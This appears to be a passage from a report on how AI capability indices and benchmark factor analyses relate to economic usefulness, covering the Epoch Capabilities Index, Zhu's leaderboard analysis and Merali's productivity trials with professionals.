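Kearns (2026) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the three-factor model's fit to the data was below the usual standard in social science. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with so few language models. They repeated the analysis with a method better suited to small samples and again found three factors. All the language models in their analysis date from early 2023 or before, so the results may not describe current ones.

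The number of factors researchers find also depends on their rule for how many to keep. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study that used a different rule and found eight factors among 60 models on 44 benchmarks. These studies are therefore weak evidence about how many separate abilities AI systems have, but in all of them test scores tend to rise together.

Model size may explain part of the general factor, but not all of it. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in a model. Zhu reports that when Kearns adjusted another set of scores for scale, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

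### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on the assumption that one scale is enough to measure AI models' capabilities. Epoch AI calculates it from results on 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, and older models were never tested on the newest ones, so a plain average would be unfair to models tested on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore uses *item response theory*, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams.

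Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method as stitching benchmarks together. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If two models have been tested on the same benchmark, their scores on it link the other benchmarks each has been tested on.

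In an invented example, a model with a capability of 145 takes two tests with a = 0.2, one with a difficulty of 140 and the other 155. Its expected scores are 73% and 12%. A model with a capability of 155 would score 95% and 50%. The same ten-point improvement adds 22 percentage points on the easier test and 38 on the harder one.

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and says that its values are meaningful only in comparison with other models. For example, GPT-5 mini had an index value of about 142 in a set of results from Epoch AI. It scored 78% on a practice version of a mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, which has much harder problems. A firm that knew only the index value could not tell whether to expect a score near 78% or near 19% on its own work.

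A single scale also fits some systems badly. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI's capabilities, reports Epoch AI's warning that specialised models can have low index values despite being very good in their own field. The choice of index can affect conclusions too. The audit tested three hypotheses with the ECI and repeated the tests with two other indices. Two hypotheses held up on both, but the third held up on only one.

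### Whether economic benchmarks measure something different

If benchmarks based on paid work measured a separate ability, a firm would have good reason to look at them instead of a general index. Zhu tested whether they do, using a copy of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The leaderboard had enough results for 421 configurations, each a model at a particular level of reasoning effort. The main analysis used the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

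Zhu classed four of the benchmarks as economic: GDPval, the command-line test Terminal-Bench v2.1, and two customer-service tests from the τ-bench family. The other eight covered areas such as science, long documents and following instructions. Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and the standards for judging them before collecting the scores.

#### The structure of the scores

When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. The models' release dates accounted for about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505). Newer models tend to do better on everything, so two benchmarks can be highly correlated even if they require different abilities.

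Zhu therefore removed the part of each score predictable from the release date and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points, which just missed the 15-point standard Zhu had set. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7.

The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Only one factor passed the test set in advance, which required a factor to be stronger than those found in random data of the same size. With 96 rows of data, a small but real economic factor could easily fail this test.

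In the three-factor version, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor. But so did a harder command-line test that Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and a general-knowledge test that penalises invented answers. The factor might therefore reflect an ability to work as an agent, or to avoid certain errors, rather than anything specific to paid work.

#### Predicting a missing score

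Zhu also tried to predict scores on each economic benchmark from scores on the other 11 benchmarks. Zhu fitted the method to four-fifths of the configurations, predicted scores for the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every configuration had a prediction. The table shows how much of the variance in the four economic benchmarks each set of predictors explained.

| Information used | Variance explained |
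|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 45.9% |
| First factor only | 11.0% |
| Average of the other 11 scores | 77.1% |
| Three factors | 80.8% |

A plain average of the tests did nearly as well as three factors. The first factor alone did badly, even though it accounted for most of the common variance. Zhu notes that the data don't determine its exact direction well. An index that averages many tests may therefore be more useful than a factor extracted from them.

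With *ridge regression*, the method that predicted best, using three factors reduced the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. This gain was small but unlikely to be due to chance. The same approach improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks slightly more, so the average leaves out some information about models in general, not only about their economic usefulness.

The result reversed when Zhu used two methods based on decision trees, which predict a score by repeatedly dividing the models into groups. With these methods, three factors predicted scores less accurately than the average did on all four economic benchmarks. The tree methods were less accurate than ridge and had little data to learn from, so the ridge result probably deserves more weight. But the plan had not specified a method, and the finding depends on that choice, so it needs testing on another leaderboard.

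When Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, so the 77% also does not measure how well academic tests alone predict economic ones. For example, the prediction for one customer-service test could draw on the result of the other customer-service test. Zhu did not run the stricter test of removing all four economic benchmarks at once. Wan and colleagues found that benchmarks written for particular occupations predicted GDPval scores better than generic ones, which also suggests that a test's content matters.

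#### Choosing between leading models

An index is most accurate when the systems differ greatly, but buyers usually compare a few recent models with similar scores. Studies of hiring had the same problem of limited range.

Suppose the averages of the models on a firm's shortlist are spread only 30% as widely as those of the 96 configurations, and predictions for them are just as uncertain. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so the explained part shrinks from 77% of the original variance to about 7%, while the unexplained part stays at 23%. The average would then explain only about 23% of the variance between the shortlisted models (7 ÷ 30). It could still separate a leading model from a two-year-old one, but it would often rank two leading models in the wrong order for a particular job.

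Individual models can also fall far from the pattern. Grok 4.3 with reasoning turned off did more than a standard deviation better on GDPval than its other scores predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse than predicted.

### A perfect ranking with no usable system

Even an index that always ranked systems correctly could not show whether any of them was good enough. In the earlier invoice example, a clerk makes no mistakes and costs $2 per invoice, while a system costs $0.20 plus the cost of its mistakes. The table adds four invented systems and shows the total cost per invoice at two different costs per mistake.

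| System | Index | Accuracy | Cost if a mistake costs $300 | Cost if a mistake costs $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 130 | 90% | $30.20 | $3.20 |
| Q | 140 | 93% | $21.20 | $2.30 |
| R | 150 | 96% | $12.20 | $1.40 |
| S | 160 | 98% | $6.20 | $0.80 |

The index ranks the systems correctly, but if mistakes cost $300 each, the firm should use none of them, because even S costs three times as much as the clerk. Progress from P to S would be a large gain on the index but would save the firm nothing. If mistakes cost $30 each, R and S are worth using, although their index values are unchanged.

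Prunty and colleagues make a similar point using the example of a high jumper. A coach who knows only that she cleared 85% of her attempts can't tell whether she can clear two metres, because the bar may have been low. The coach needs to know how high she can jump and how high the bar is. ADeLe and capability profiles are meant to measure both an AI system's abilities and the demands of a task, by rating test questions for the abilities they require.

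Researchers can convert an index value into an expected score on a task if they have enough results from that task. Epoch AI does this by fitting a curve for each benchmark of expected score against index value. The firm could do the same for its invoices, but it would first have to run several systems on them, and by then it would know how accurate those systems were. The curve would mainly help the firm guess when a future model might reach 99.4%, the accuracy it needs if a mistake costs $300.

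### Trials with professionals

All of these studies of AI compare test scores with other test scores. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, instead measured how much people at work benefited from using better models. Merali randomly assigned professionals to models trained with different amounts of *compute*, the number of calculations used in training. Models trained with more compute generally score higher on tests, though compute isn't a measure of intelligence.

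In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 translators translate short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, using one of 13 models or no AI. Experienced translators graded the results. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute reduced the time per task by 12.3% and raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Translators who had been slow on a test without AI saved 21.1% of their time with each tenfold increase, while faster ones saved 4.9%.

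A second paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) extended the trial to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks, which included evaluating supplier contracts and interpreting statistical tests, took about 26 minutes on average. Each year of progress in AI models was associated with an 8% reduction in task time, or about two minutes. The separate effect of compute was a 6% reduction for each tenfold increase, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

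The type of task mattered too. On analysis and writing, each year of progress reduced completion time by 10.7%. On tasks with several steps and outside software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the reduction was 4.8% and could have been due to chance. The models were chatbots with no access to tools, so the trial provides little evidence of how much current agents would help with such tasks.

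#### Better models without better work

Merali measured quality on the analysis and writing tasks by having graders score the work from 0 to 7. People working without AI averaged 3.52. When models answered alone, their grades rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best averaged more than 6. Surprisingly, people who worked with AI averaged about 4.35 whether their model was weak or strong.

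People therefore improved the work of weak models and made the work of the strongest ones worse, even though a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. Merali concludes that people can only improve on output that is slightly better than their own. Some may also have failed to recognise a good answer, or asked the model for help with only part of the task. In each case, the worker limited the quality of the result, and a more capable model could not raise it.

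The translators' grades did rise with better models, so the problem doesn't affect every job. A translator may be able to judge a sentence more easily than a consultant can judge a whole report. An index could therefore accurately predict the quality of an AI system's own work but not how much the system improves its users' work.

Random assignment makes these results stronger evidence of usefulness than correlations between benchmarks. However, Merali could randomize which model each person used but not each model's compute. With only 13 models in each trial, another difference between them, such as training data, could explain part of the trend. The tasks were also short, and mistakes had no real consequences for anyone.

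#### From minutes saved to economic value

Merali used both trials to forecast the effect of AI on the US economy over ten years, using a formula from Acemoglu:

productivity gain = share of work affected × average gain on that work × labour's share of costs

Both forecasts assume that AI affects 19.9% of work and that labour accounts for 57% of its costs. In 2024 Merali assumed an average gain of 61.2% on that work, which gives a total gain of 6.9%. The 2025 forecast assumed an average gain of 175%, which raises the total to 19.9%.

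The 175% comes from applying the 8% annual reduction in time for five more years. If time fell by only 4.8% a year, as it did on the tasks with outside software, the gain would be about 132% and the total about 15%. The forecast also applies results from tasks that took less than an hour to all affected work. It counts only the time people save and leaves out the cost of mistakes, which determined whether any of the four invented systems was worth using.
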